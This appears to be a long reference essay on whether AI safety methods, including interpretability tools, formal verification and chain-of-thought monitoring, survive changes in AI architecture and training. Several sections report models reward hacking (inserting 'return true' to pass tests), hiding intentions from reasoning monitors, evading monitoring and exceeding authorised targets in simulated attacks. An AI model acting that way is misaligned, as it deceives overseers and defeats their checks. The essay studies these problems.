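One early objection to Olah and colleagues was that a recurrent network might be much harder to interpret than an image classifier. New recurrent designs let researchers test this. Mamba keeps a fixed-size running state instead of attending to earlier tokens, and RWKV works in a broadly similar way. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) tested three tools that had worked on transformers: steering and the tuned lens on both designs, and a set of probes on Mamba only.

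Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations. Researchers find the direction by averaging the difference in activations between paired answers, one that shows the behaviour and one that does not. Adding it, multiplied by some strength, should make the behaviour more or less likely. Paulo and colleagues tested probes meant to find out what a model knows when it gives a wrong answer. They trained models to answer falsely whenever a prompt mentioned "Bob" and truthfully when it mentioned "Alice", then fitted the probes on easy Alice questions and tested them on hard Bob questions.

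The table compares a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters and a transformer of similar size, both pretrained on the same text. A probe score is the chance that the probe ranks a random true case above a random false one, so random guessing scores 0.5. The scores for the last two tools come from a simple kind of probe that uses the difference between two averages.

| Tool | Mamba | Transformer |
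|---|---|---|
| Steering: largest change in the probability of a behaviour | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Tuned lens | Predictions improve steadily with depth | The same |
| Probe for the true answer on hard Bob questions | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Telling hard Bob questions from hard Alice questions | 0.82 | 0.85 |

The tools had limits on transformers too. Steering had little or no effect on several behaviours in either model, and probes did no better than guessing on two arithmetic tasks in both. Paulo and colleagues had expected recurrent models to be easier to steer because all their information about earlier text passes through a compact state. Steering through the state worked, but adding it to ordinary steering helped only slightly. They did not test methods for finding circuits.

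### Comparing features and circuits

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) tested universality more directly by comparing two models trained on the same text, a Mamba model with 130 million parameters and Pythia, a transformer with 160 million. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features on the 768-number activations of each layer in both models. Then they ran a million tokens through both models and, for each transformer feature, looked for the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it most closely.

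The average best correlation between features in the two architectures was 0.74. For comparison, Wang and colleagues trained a second set of autoencoders on the same transformer, and its features matched the first set's at 0.81. Features from two transformers of the same design, trained from different random starts, matched at 0.76. Changing the architecture therefore lowered the average correlation by only about 0.02 more than retraining the same one did. When the researchers compared individual neurons instead of features, they found almost no match between the architectures.

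The closest matches were mostly simple features, such as a particular punctuation mark or word ending. Complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, and features with correlations below about 0.2 were mostly uninterpretable. This is a problem for safety because the features that matter most, such as deception, are probably complex. Sparse autoencoders also capture only some of what a model represents, and the missing part could differ more between designs.

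Wang and colleagues then looked for the induction circuit in Mamba, which has no attention heads. They replaced one internal signal at a time with the signal from a slightly altered text and measured how much the prediction changed. They found a computation similar to the one in transformers. Mamba combines each token with the one before it and stores the pair in its running state, where a later repeat of the first token can retrieve the second. But it combines the two tokens with a short convolution, and it writes the pair into the state one position late, for unknown reasons. The comparison was qualitative and covered one simple behaviour.

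A more recent comparison is less informative than it looks. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders* (Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues, 2026) reports that 99.98% of a Mamba model's features align with features in a small transformer. The researchers counted two features as aligned if the overlap between the tokens they were active on scored above 0.35, so two features that were each active on 100 tokens would pass if they shared 52. They set that threshold after seeing the data and did not measure how much overlap arises by chance. The highest overlap was 0.41, whereas Wang and colleagues found many almost perfect matches.

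These tests suggest that the hypotheses about features and circuits held up across architectures, as did several tools. Descriptions of specific parts did not carry over. Knowing how a curve detector works doesn't help explain an induction circuit, and a catalogue of attention heads can't be applied to a model that has none. Even the tools that carried over need new work for every model. Wang and colleagues, for example, had to train 36 autoencoders to compare two networks that were tiny by 2024 standards.

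### Will the tools fail when storage changes?

All of these tests involve models that keep information in forms the tools can read. Gabriel Alfour, of the AI company Conjecture, argued in 2022 that this might not last, and that interpretability research might become useless just when AI becomes dangerous. AI agents will be able to take notes and use outside tools, so some of what they know will be stored outside their weights and activations. Developers may also train models not to represent certain concepts internally, and a model could then learn to represent those concepts in some other way.

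Christiano replied that networks change how they represent information all the time. If such changes are frequent, he argued, researchers can study them in weaker systems, and anyone who expects a single decisive change should explain why it would coincide with the danger. Researchers can also train a small model against an interpretability tool now and see whether it learns to evade the tool. He thought it more likely than not that developers wouldn't train against their tools in this way. He considered plain-text notes easier to supervise than activations, so storing information in notes would worry him mainly if training also shaped them into a private code.

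The tests on Mamba support part of his reply. Mamba changed how language models store earlier text, and within a year of its release researchers had checked several tools on it and found that they mostly worked. But nobody had trained those models to evade the tools, which is the harder case. Gurnee and colleagues came a little closer to it. They trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it, and found that it behaved better even without interruptions and that words such as "honest" appeared more often in the lens. This shows that training can change what the lens displays even when it doesn't target the lens. If developers began to choose models for their reassuring readouts, the readouts would become weaker evidence.

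Christiano's larger concession was that a plan could emerge as a model interacts with its notes, tools or copies of itself, without any single part representing the whole plan. Reading one model's activations might not reveal such a plan, whatever the architecture.

### Are the survivors typical?

Nobody knows how often safety research aimed at a general level lasts. The two examples here, preference learning and interpretability, are well known because they lasted, and there is no full list of safety methods from 2017 with a record of what became of them.

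The 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues provides a partial check because it lists rival methods of the time. It cites ten earlier studies, published from 2011 to 2016, of reinforcement learning from human ratings or rankings. Few people today have heard of them. One from 2012 already used comparisons of short clips, but assumed that the reward depended on features that people had coded by hand. Later work kept the comparisons but not the hand-coded features. Other approaches at the time inferred a reward from expert demonstrations, or treated training as a cooperative game between a person and a robot. Both are at least as general as preference learning, but neither became a standard stage in training language models.

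Some interpretability work has been forgotten. *Input Switched Affine Networks* (2016) introduced a recurrent architecture designed to be easy to interpret, and mentions several methods for analysing LSTMs. Within about two years, transformers had begun to replace the networks these methods were made for. Some of that work may still have been useful because researchers learned from it, but it doesn't appear in a list of methods that carried over.

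The tests by Paulo and Wang are less exposed to this problem, because the researchers chose the methods before knowing whether they would work on Mamba. But they chose tools that were already popular for transformers, and failed attempts are less likely to be published. The tests show that successful tools can keep working after one change of architecture, but they give little evidence of how often a new safety method will.

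### Did adoption keep preference learning alive?

Apart from its level of abstraction, preference learning may also have lasted because companies built their training around it. Once it made chatbots more useful, they hired people to compare answers, wrote software for reward models and planned a training stage for them. Developers then built later models to be compatible with preference learning, so the 2017 researchers may have helped shape future systems more than they predicted them.

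The dates support both explanations. The method had already moved from convolutional networks to transformers by 2019, three years before ChatGPT, so commercial adoption can't explain that move. But the move wasn't an independent test, because OpenAI was working on both the method and the language models. After 2022, adoption probably mattered more. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks later reused much of the existing procedure. Problems with learned rewards are more important today partly because this research succeeded.

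A safety researcher could therefore make a method last by getting developers to adopt it early. Developers are harder to persuade when the method doesn't improve the product. Companies had a commercial reason to pay for preference learning because it made models more pleasant to use, but they can leave out interpretability without their customers noticing.

This makes interpretability a better test of whether general methods last on their own. Mamba's designers wanted to process long texts efficiently and were not aiming for interpretability, yet steering, lenses and sparse autoencoders worked on it. These methods worked partly because Mamba kept the residual connections that transformers also have. A design without residual connections would be a much harder test.

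## Which safety research was tied to one design?

Steering and lenses still worked after the architecture changed because they needed little more than residual connections and gradients. Other safety methods need more specific features. Early formal verification relied on the ReLU activation function being piecewise linear, and was applied to networks with a few hundred neurons. Monitoring of written reasoning needs a model that reasons in text, so it became a serious research topic only with the reasoning models of 2024.

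### Proving what a small network can't do

Formal verification tries to prove a statement about every input in some range, whereas testing covers only the inputs that someone tried. One early use was on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its engineers were exploring whether 45 small neural networks totalling under 3 megabytes could replace a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. Each network took in five measurements, such as the distance and angle to an approaching aircraft, and scored five pieces of advice: a weak or strong turn to either side, or "clear of conflict". Earlier certification work had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, which can't rule out a bad answer somewhere between the tested points.

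Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked these networks with *Reluplex*, an algorithm built for the activation max(0, z). A neuron with this activation is either on, and outputs its input unchanged, or off, and outputs zero. If the state of every neuron is known, the network is just a set of linear equations, and a standard method called simplex can find out whether any input breaks a given rule. But the states depend on the input, and each ACAS Xu network has 300 such neurons, which gives 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) combinations of states. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that every known algorithm can take exponentially longer as the network grows.

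The algorithm can skip many combinations. For example, a network might have an input x between −1 and 1, two neurons h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, −x), and an output y = h₁ + h₂. To prove that y never exceeds 1.5, the algorithm looks for an input where it does.

- Each neuron is at most 1, so y is at most 2. That isn't enough to settle it.
- Suppose h₁ is on, so x is at least 0. Then h₂ is zero and y = x, which is at most 1.
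- Suppose h₁ is off, so x is at most 0. Then y = −x, which is again at most 1.

Fixing the state of h₁ also fixed h₂, so one split was enough. Reluplex lets neurons violate the max(0, z) rule during the search, repairs them one at a time, and splits only on a neuron that has needed five repairs. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about 10% of the neurons often settled all the others.

| Claim | Networks tested | Result |
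|---|---|---|
| "Clear of conflict" scores below a set threshold (a low score is good) if the other aircraft is distant and much slower | 45 | Proved for 41, time ran out on 4 |
| "Clear of conflict" is never the worst-scored advice in similar conditions | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
| The network never advises "clear of conflict" with an aircraft directly ahead (two versions) | 42 each | Proved for all |
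| With a large vertical separation, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | Time ran out |
| With a large vertical separation and previous advice of "weak left", it advises "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False |

Engineers judged the 35 failures acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. The last failure was a real disagreement with the lookup table, and they planned to fix it by retraining. Checking the first claim took about four and a half days of computing in total. The proofs were not fully rigorous, because the program used rounded arithmetic. They also covered only the network's advice, not whether an aircraft following it would avoid a collision.

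The time a proof takes depends on the range of inputs as well as the number of neurons, because a wider range leaves more neurons undecided. For one test point, Katz and colleagues took 6 seconds to prove that changing the inputs by up to 0.01 could not alter the advice, and four hours to prove it for changes of up to 0.1. Proving the same for all inputs at once requires two copies of the network side by side, and they did this only for small networks.

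Later tools mostly calculate bounds layer by layer on graphics processors. They can handle image classifiers with millions of parameters, but usually only for tiny changes to one picture at a time. Some researchers are still extending the 2017 algorithm. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) adapts it to convolutional networks, which other tools had handled for years. Nobody has proved anything comparable about a frontier language model.

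Formal verification is hard to apply to frontier models partly because their design has changed. Attention and gated activations multiply varying quantities together, so a transformer doesn't reduce to linear equations once every neuron's state is known. But bound-based tools can handle other activations, and two other obstacles would remain even if frontier models still used max(0, z) throughout. The models have billions of active parameters, and nobody knows how to write "never gives dangerous help" as a formula over all possible texts. Verification was tied more to small networks with precisely stated requirements than to any architecture, and it remains useful for those networks.

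### Reading a model's reasoning

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before it answers, and a monitor, usually another language model, can read this text and flag signs of misbehaviour. The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private* describes how OpenAI researchers tried this while training a frontier reasoning model. The model often wrote that it was about to cheat, with phrases such as "Let's hack". In one case it was supposed to write a complex function, but it found that the tests didn't check the function properly and inserted "return true" instead.

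*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why monitoring a model's written reasoning works. First, models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. Second, the structure of a transformer forces them to write down intermediate results in long calculations. Information moves up through the layers and forward to later tokens, so a result from the top layer can get back to the bottom layer only if the model writes it down as a token and reads it in again. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, has 61 layers. If each layer can do one step, a calculation with 500 steps in strict sequence takes at least nine passes through the network, with at least eight written tokens in between.

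Those tokens don't have to be readable, though in practice they mostly are, because pretraining on human text teaches models to use words roughly as people do. The necessity argument also covers only hard tasks, so a harmful act that takes little planning might not show up in the text.

Korbak and colleagues call the opportunity "fragile", and several design choices could weaken or end it:

- Reasoning that isn't in words. A looped transformer runs each token through the same block of layers several times before writing anything. Running a ten-layer block eight times gives 80 layers' worth of steps without producing a single word.
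- Training directly on the reasoning. When the OpenAI researchers penalised "bad thoughts", the model learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating.
- Indirect pressure. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training the answers to look good may also affect the reasoning.
- Much more reinforcement learning on final results. If only the answer earns a reward, nothing in that stage keeps the text in plain English, and some earlier experiments saw language models drift away from it.

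Looping changes the architecture, and the other three change the training recipe. These are the two levels that have changed most since 2012, and monitoring is vulnerable to changes in either.

### What happened with GPT-6 Astra

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models were bad at changing how they reason in writing when told to, and called this reassuring. Six months later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) said that Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. When researchers told the models to change how they wrote out their reasoning, on stretches of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. Some of Astra's successful simulated attacks contained no written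 reasoning.

Some tests found a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, even better at evading monitoring, according to OpenAI's system card as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Most of the evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes from tests in which researchers told it to. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden inside unrelated text, and suggested that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning, which fits the necessity argument. It also reported that Astra got about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. That is good news, but fewer flags are weaker evidence of better behaviour if the monitor has less to read.

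Two days before Astra's release, the tech publication The Information reported that part of the model uses a looped design. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. He also expected monitoring to become harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model …*, reports that several critics worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. Those companies have a reason to copy it, since studies have found that looped transformers can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Pachocki and one of the critics, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, had signed the 2025 paper.

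*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) later studied the causes and found support for both sides. Better pretraining and some architectural changes made models more capable without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text could make them better at controlling what they write. These two abilities are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but the study concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as developers scale them up. If so, keeping the ordinary transformer would slow the decline but not stop it.

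Showing a monitor more of a model's reasoning doesn't always help either. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's system card doesn't give the number of records or explain the result. One possible explanation is that models from the same family share blind spots.

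Other safety work also relies on readable reasoning. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that training cut covert actions by the model o3 from 13% to 0.4% in tests, but says the results depend on being able to read and trust the models' reasoning. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) discusses safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Its approach requires the most advanced systems to remain language models whose written reasoning a monitor can follow. If the reasoning becomes unreadable, the paper suggests training another model to translate it into text.

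Even if monitoring stops working in a few years, it has already been useful. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that reading the models' reasoning was one of the only ways investigators could reconstruct the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Korbak and colleagues asked developers to consider monitorability when choosing an architecture, which would help monitoring keep working. But keeping reasoning readable may mean giving up a cheaper design, whereas preference learning spread because it made products better.

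### Fifteen lines of research from three agendas

These two cases were chosen because they depend on one design, so they can't show how often research fails for that reason. Research agendas are a better sample because they were written before anyone knew what would last. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses an imaginary office-cleaning robot to illustrate five problems. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) collects problems from the agendas of several institutions working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) appeared after the first very large language models.

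The table includes all five problems from 2016 and five lines of research from each later work, leaving out near-duplicates. The classification is this reference's judgment, and another reader could classify several entries differently. "Carried over" means that the problem still matters for frontier systems and that developers or researchers use at least one approach the agenda proposed. "Rebuilt" means that the problem still matters but developers and researchers mostly handle it in another way. "Dropped" means that the line plays little part in work on frontier systems.

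| Year | Line of research | Reading | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Avoiding side effects | Rebuilt | Tests of whether agents stay within their instructions have replaced formulas for impact |
| 2016 | Avoiding reward hacking | Carried over | Developers still repair flawed training environments by hand |
| 2016 | Oversight with scarce feedback | Carried over | Reward models learn from a limited number of human judgements |
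| 2016 | Safe exploration | Carried over | Agents practise in simulated or isolated environments |
| 2016 | Changes between training and use | Rebuilt | Developers rely on broad training data more than on statistical corrections |
| 2018 | Reliable agent design, from decision theory and logic | Dropped | Its leading institute has turned mainly to policy |
| 2018 | Corrigibility (accepting correction) | Rebuilt | Training and outside controls have replaced special goal formulas |
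| 2018 | Intelligibility | Carried over | Interpretability tools work on language models |
| 2018 | Malign belief distributions | Dropped | It concerns an ideal reasoner that nobody can build |
| 2018 | Decision-making by agents that are part of their world | Dropped | Developers treat the practical side as reward hacking |
| 2021 | Resisting deliberate attacks | Carried over | Developers search for jailbreaks and train against them |
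| 2021 | Anomaly detection | Rebuilt | Language models that read an agent's actions do much of this work |
| 2021 | Calibration (confidence that matches accuracy) | Carried over | Test-makers still report it alongside scores |
| 2021 | Honest outputs | Carried over | OpenAI tests whether models admit problems when they report on their work |
| 2021 | Backdoors (hidden triggers) | Carried over | Anthropic researchers planted and studied them in language models in 2024 |

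In total, eight lines of research carried over, four were rebuilt and three were dropped. These counts aren't an estimate of a survival rate, because prominent researchers wrote all three works and the 2021 lines have had only five years to fail.

Later work still uses the lists. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the 2016 problems with real cases and finds aspects that the original framework doesn't adequately address. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) uses the 2016 and 2021 lists to describe the field.

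The specific remedies have carried over less well than the problems. Amodei and colleagues proposed ten remedies for reward hacking, and only two are plainly routine on frontier models: careful engineering, and training a reward model in advance. For side effects, they suggested penalising an agent for the difference between the world after it acts and the world had it done nothing. They noted that this difference depends on how one measures it, since a spinning fan might count as constant or constantly changing. Researchers built small test worlds for the idea, and *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes one in which an agent has to reach a target without causing an irreversible change.

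By 2026 developers were testing whether agents exceed their instructions. In a test prompted by the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI found that Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases and Astra in none. The UK institute's simulations gave the opposite ranking, according to Financial Express, with Astra completing an attack on outside targets in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%. Astra did this much less often when its instructions stated what was off limits. The problem Amodei and colleagues described still exists, but instructions in ordinary language now serve the purpose they had hoped a formula would serve.

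In 2016, safe exploration was arguably the most studied of the five problems, mostly with robots and helicopters in mind. A language model learning to predict text doesn't explore, so the problem became pressing again only when agents began to practise with real tools. After the July attack, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, partly, it said, to harden isolation and network controls. The 2016 proposals had already included keeping a learner inside a space where its mistakes can't do much harm.

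### Did the others fail because they chose the wrong level?

Seven of the fifteen lines of safety research did not carry over, and none of them seems to have failed because it was tied to a convolutional network or an LSTM.

The three dropped lines of research were more abstract than the level at which AI has stayed stable. They were about ideal reasoners, whatever those might be made of, so no change of architecture could have undermined them. The problem was that they were too far removed from any system that someone could train and test. Everitt and colleagues noted that newer agendas were trying to connect "lofty" problems to concrete machine learning, and said it was unclear how much malign belief distributions would affect a practical agent. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had led the work on reliable agent design, had decided by 2024 to prioritize policy and public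 communication because it thought technical research was very unlikely to succeed in time. It is hard to tell whether these lines were dropped because they were intractable or because researchers lost interest, since people tend to leave a problem when they stop making progress on it.

Language models made side effects, corrigibility and anomaly detection easier to address. In 2015 researchers tried to write a goal that would leave an agent willing to be switched off, but none of their formulas had all the properties they wanted. Developers now train models to accept correction and add controls that don't depend on the model's cooperation. OpenAI told two members of Congress that it was developing "automated shutdown capabilities" (Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*). Anomaly detectors in 2021 still couldn't reliably recognise random noise as unusual,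 whereas a language model can read a record of an agent's actions and point out what looks wrong.

The statistical corrections for changes between training and use did not scale. The best-known one weights each training example by how common it is in use divided by how common it was in training. If night-time photographs are 10% of the training set but 50% of the photographs the system is used on, each one counts five times. This requires good estimates of both frequencies, which are hard to get for photographs and hopeless for all the text that people might type. If a kind of input never appeared in training, the formula divides by zero. Training on far more varied data avoids the calculation, though it doesn't guarantee that the system will work well in use.

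The sample can't show that tying research to a design is harmless, because agendas list problems, which are general almost by definition. Work on a single architecture appears lower down, among the tools and remedies. Agendas also miss work that only becomes possible with a new design. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues came close to proposing that written reasoning be monitored when they asked for models whose outputs faithfully represent what the models know. But reasoning models did not yet exist, so nobody could have listed monitoring them as a problem ready for research.

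## How long can the stable level be expected to last?

"The current paradigm", meaning the accepted way of building frontier AI, could be almost sure to last another ten years or almost sure not to, depending on how much the phrase covers. Researchers at Google DeepMind have published a broad definition and a narrow one.

### Two definitions of the current paradigm

In their 2025 safety plan, Shah and colleagues define a paradigm in which developers increase computation and data, use learning and search to turn these into abilities, and invent algorithms that get more out of the computation and data. The definition also covers the tools and agent software around a model. The only two alternatives they name as falling outside it are systems that hardly learn at all, such as the expert systems of the 1980s, whose engineers wrote the rules by hand, and mind uploading, which means running a copy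 of a human brain on a computer. Elsewhere they narrow the scope to large general-purpose models that get their abilities through gradient descent, which is close to the stable level.

Genewein and colleagues describe the paradigm of 2026 in much more detail. In their account, developers pretrain a large transformer on human-generated data, fine-tune it in several stages, and release it with frozen parameters. Written reasoning, retrieval and tools then help the model further when it is used. Genewein and colleagues divide possible changes into evolutions of this paradigm and "more dramatic" paradigm shifts, such as completely new architectures or ways of optimising.

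The table applies each definition to some possible events. The DeepMind researchers did not classify every case, so some entries are inferences from their wording.

| Event | Broad definition (2025) | Stable level | Narrow definition (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent layers such as Mamba replace attention | No break | No break | Evolution |
| Models keep changing their weights after release | No break | No break if they learn by gradient descent | Evolution |
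| Reinforcement learning replaces text as the first training stage | No break | No break | Paradigm shift |
| Developers set a network's weights without gradient descent | No break | Break | Paradigm shift |
| Engineers go back to writing rules by hand | Break | Break | Paradigm shift |

Genewein and colleagues count a topic as an evolution rather than a shift if a very large and active community already works on it with frontier-scale models. By that standard, a radical idea becomes an evolution once enough people take it up, so nobody could tell from the technical change alone whether the paradigm had ended.

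### When is a description too vague?

It is easy to find a description that never breaks. "A computer program" fits every frontier system so far and will probably fit those of 2055, but nobody can plan research around it. A useful description should pass two tests:

1. It excludes real alternatives, meaning methods that people have seriously used or proposed for the strongest systems.
2. It implies something about the systems it covers that a looser description does not.

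The description "a neural network trained by gradient descent" passes both tests. It excludes evolved programs, as well as the hand-designed features and support vector machines that led computer vision before 2012. It also implies that nobody set the network's billions of weights by hand, and that researchers can compute gradients through the trained network, which the Jacobian lens requires.

The broad definition does less well. It excludes two alternatives, but neither is competing to be the frontier in 2026. It arguably includes IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997 mainly by searching enormous numbers of positions and has little in common with a language model. The definition does have a real implication, which is that developers will need an accurate signal of whether an AI's action is good or bad. Shah and colleagues infer this because any system that learns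 or searches needs something to aim for. But the implication belongs to the level of systems optimised against a measure.

The narrow definition easily passes both tests, but it has described the leading language models only since about 2022. Genewein and colleagues also report a relatively broad consensus that this recipe won't reach human-level AI without additions.

### The case for continuation

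Shah and colleagues call their forecast the "current paradigm continuation assumption": the paradigm will remain the main way of improving frontier AI for the foreseeable future. Two things could prove them wrong. Progress could stall before AI becomes dangerous, or developers could abandon the paradigm for another. They offer three claims against a stall:

1. Computation, data and better algorithms drove past progress. The computation used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024.
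2. These inputs can plausibly keep growing at about the same rate until 2030. A 2024 study by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues looked for limits in electricity, chips, data and the minimum time a network needs for each training step. It concluded that a run 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's should be feasible by 2030.
3. Further growth in the inputs will keep making AI more capable.

They offer three more against a switch:

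4. The current paradigm has a large head start in money and expertise. Companies have bought chips and trained engineers specifically for it.
5. As long as it keeps delivering, investors have less reason to fund riskier and slower alternatives.
6. No mature alternative shows similar promise or progress.

The evidence for the first claim is strong. The second claim rests on a detailed study but covers only five years. Shah and colleagues expect the paradigm to last longer but don't try to estimate how much longer.

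The head start gives only limited protection, because a successor may be able to use the same hardware. AlexNet ran on two consumer graphics cards, so its developers could overtake the older vision methods without expensive infrastructure. Today's chips are built to multiply large tables of numbers, and a successor that also relied on this operation could use most of the existing investment. The head start therefore protects large neural networks in general better than it protects any one architecture, and it protects most against methods that need different hardware.

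Shah and colleagues raise an objection to their own fifth claim. If training costs keep growing, a cheaper alternative becomes more attractive. They cite an estimate that the cost of training frontier systems grew 2.4-fold a year between 2016 and 2024. Five more years at that rate would multiply it by about 80, raising the cost of a $100 million run to about $8 billion.

They add that if progress stalled, much of their research would become less relevant, but so would the dangers it addresses. If developers abandoned the paradigm, many of the plans "will no longer be appropriate" and DeepMind would have to fundamentally rethink its approach.

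That admission should probably extend to smaller changes. Shah and colleagues set aside "goal drift", in which a system learns so much while in use that its aims change and its safety training no longer holds. They also defer the risks of an AI that edits its own weights. Neither change would break the paradigm as they define it, so their assumption could hold while parts of their plan stopped working.

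### What the critics expect instead

Yann LeCun, who trained the 1989 digit reader, left Meta after 12 years to found AMI, which builds "world models" meant to learn how the physical world behaves. AMI raised about $1 billion in its first funding round, according to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026). LeCun thinks language models are useful and handle sequences of symbols well, but in September 2026 he told an audience in Paris that they are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”* (2026). He says a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online.

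His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A language model predicts the next token itself. A JEPA predicts a summary of the missing data and can leave out detail that nobody could predict, as the newsletter Transformer explains in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. With x as the part of a video the system has seen, y as the part it hasn't, E as a network that summarises and P as a network that predicts, the basic loss is:

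‖P(E(x)) − E(y)‖²

In a video of a tree in the wind, E can record that the branches are swaying and drop the position of each leaf. But E can also make the loss zero by giving the same summary for every input, so engineers have to add a safeguard against this. E and P are neural networks, and researchers have trained the published versions by gradient descent. LeCun's proposal therefore changes the objective and the data radically but leaves the stable level intact.

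Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, made a different case in a 2025 interview with Patel, *Richard Sutton*. He said that having a goal is the essence of intelligence, and predicting the next token isn't a goal because it doesn't change the world. A language model is trained on what people said in some situation. Its training doesn't show what would have happened if it had acted, so it has no ground truth to check its knowledge against. Its weights also don't change when something unexpected happens in use. Sutton expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models because experience, unlike human text, doesn't run out.

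Patel asked why developers couldn't start with a language model and add learning from experience. Sutton replied that this is possible in principle, but that starting from human knowledge "has always turned out to be bad" in practice. He was drawing on his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, in which he argued that general methods that use more computation have repeatedly beaten methods built on human expertise. He speculated that this happens because people get locked into the approach they started with.

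The evidence since then supports part of Sutton's argument. Genewein and colleagues report that later training stages, often reinforcement learning on artificial tasks, have begun to use as much computation as pretraining, or more. But developers still run those stages on top of a pretrained model, as Patel suggested, and Karpathy's early web agents learned almost nothing without one. Sutton could reply that it is unusually easy to learn from experience in mathematics and coding, since a program can check the result. He told Patel that mathematics is more like planning, whereas an agent has to learn about the physical world by acting in it.

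Sutton helped invent policy gradient methods, the family that includes the formula used to train reasoning models. The successor he proposes to current models would have no separate pretraining stage and would keep learning throughout its life. That would be a new recipe, and possibly a new architecture, but it wouldn't require abandoning gradient descent.

The safety researcher Steven Byrnes comes closest to predicting a break in the stable level. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he says he does not expect language models to scale to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. He expects superintelligence to come from "a very different AI paradigm", which he calls brain-like AGI. It would learn the way the brain does, and neuroscientists don't know whether that resembles gradient descent. He still described brain-like AGI as qualitatively different from current AI in *Interview with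 Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff*, which was recorded after the interviewer had been surprised by how capable and well-behaved Claude Code had become.

Byrnes estimates that probably more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance focus on language models. Many of them agree, when asked directly, that AI might change a lot before superintelligence, but they answer every other question as if it won't. This is a fair criticism of prosaic alignment, which assumes that developers will scale up known techniques, and it holds even if he is wrong about the brain.

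He also expects little warning, because he thinks most of the work lies in making the new paradigm relevant at all. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of the essay replied that developers could mix the new method with language models and with more imitation than human brains use, which would make the transition smoother. Frontier AI developers have tended to add new training stages to old ones, which gives the reply some support. A method that stores knowledge in a completely different way might be harder to mix in.

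None of the three critics has shown a system that beats frontier language models at general tasks, and language models have improved a lot while the critics have been making these arguments. This is evidence against a nearby limit, but it doesn't test whether there is a more distant one. The critics' arguments also don't depend on a replacement for neural networks. The Astral Codex Ten post *New Paradigms Won't Save You* discusses how far back in the family tree of AI a successor would branch off. It lists neural networks in the 1950s, networks with several layers in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010 and transformers in 2017. It concludes that advanced AI will very likely use neural networks, because the human brain is one, and probably deep learning. The brain is good evidence that some kind of neural network is enough for advanced AI, but it is weaker evidence that developers will use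 one, and it doesn't settle how they would train it.

### Which level would each successor change?

State-space models, the family that includes Mamba, change only the architecture. World models change the objective and the data, and usually the architecture too.

Continual learning means that a system keeps learning after its release without forgetting what it knew before. It would change the training recipe, because training would no longer end. Unlike earlier changes, it would also alter the individual model after release. Developers now test one set of weights and release the same set. If each copy learned from its own users, the tests would cover only the weights it started with.

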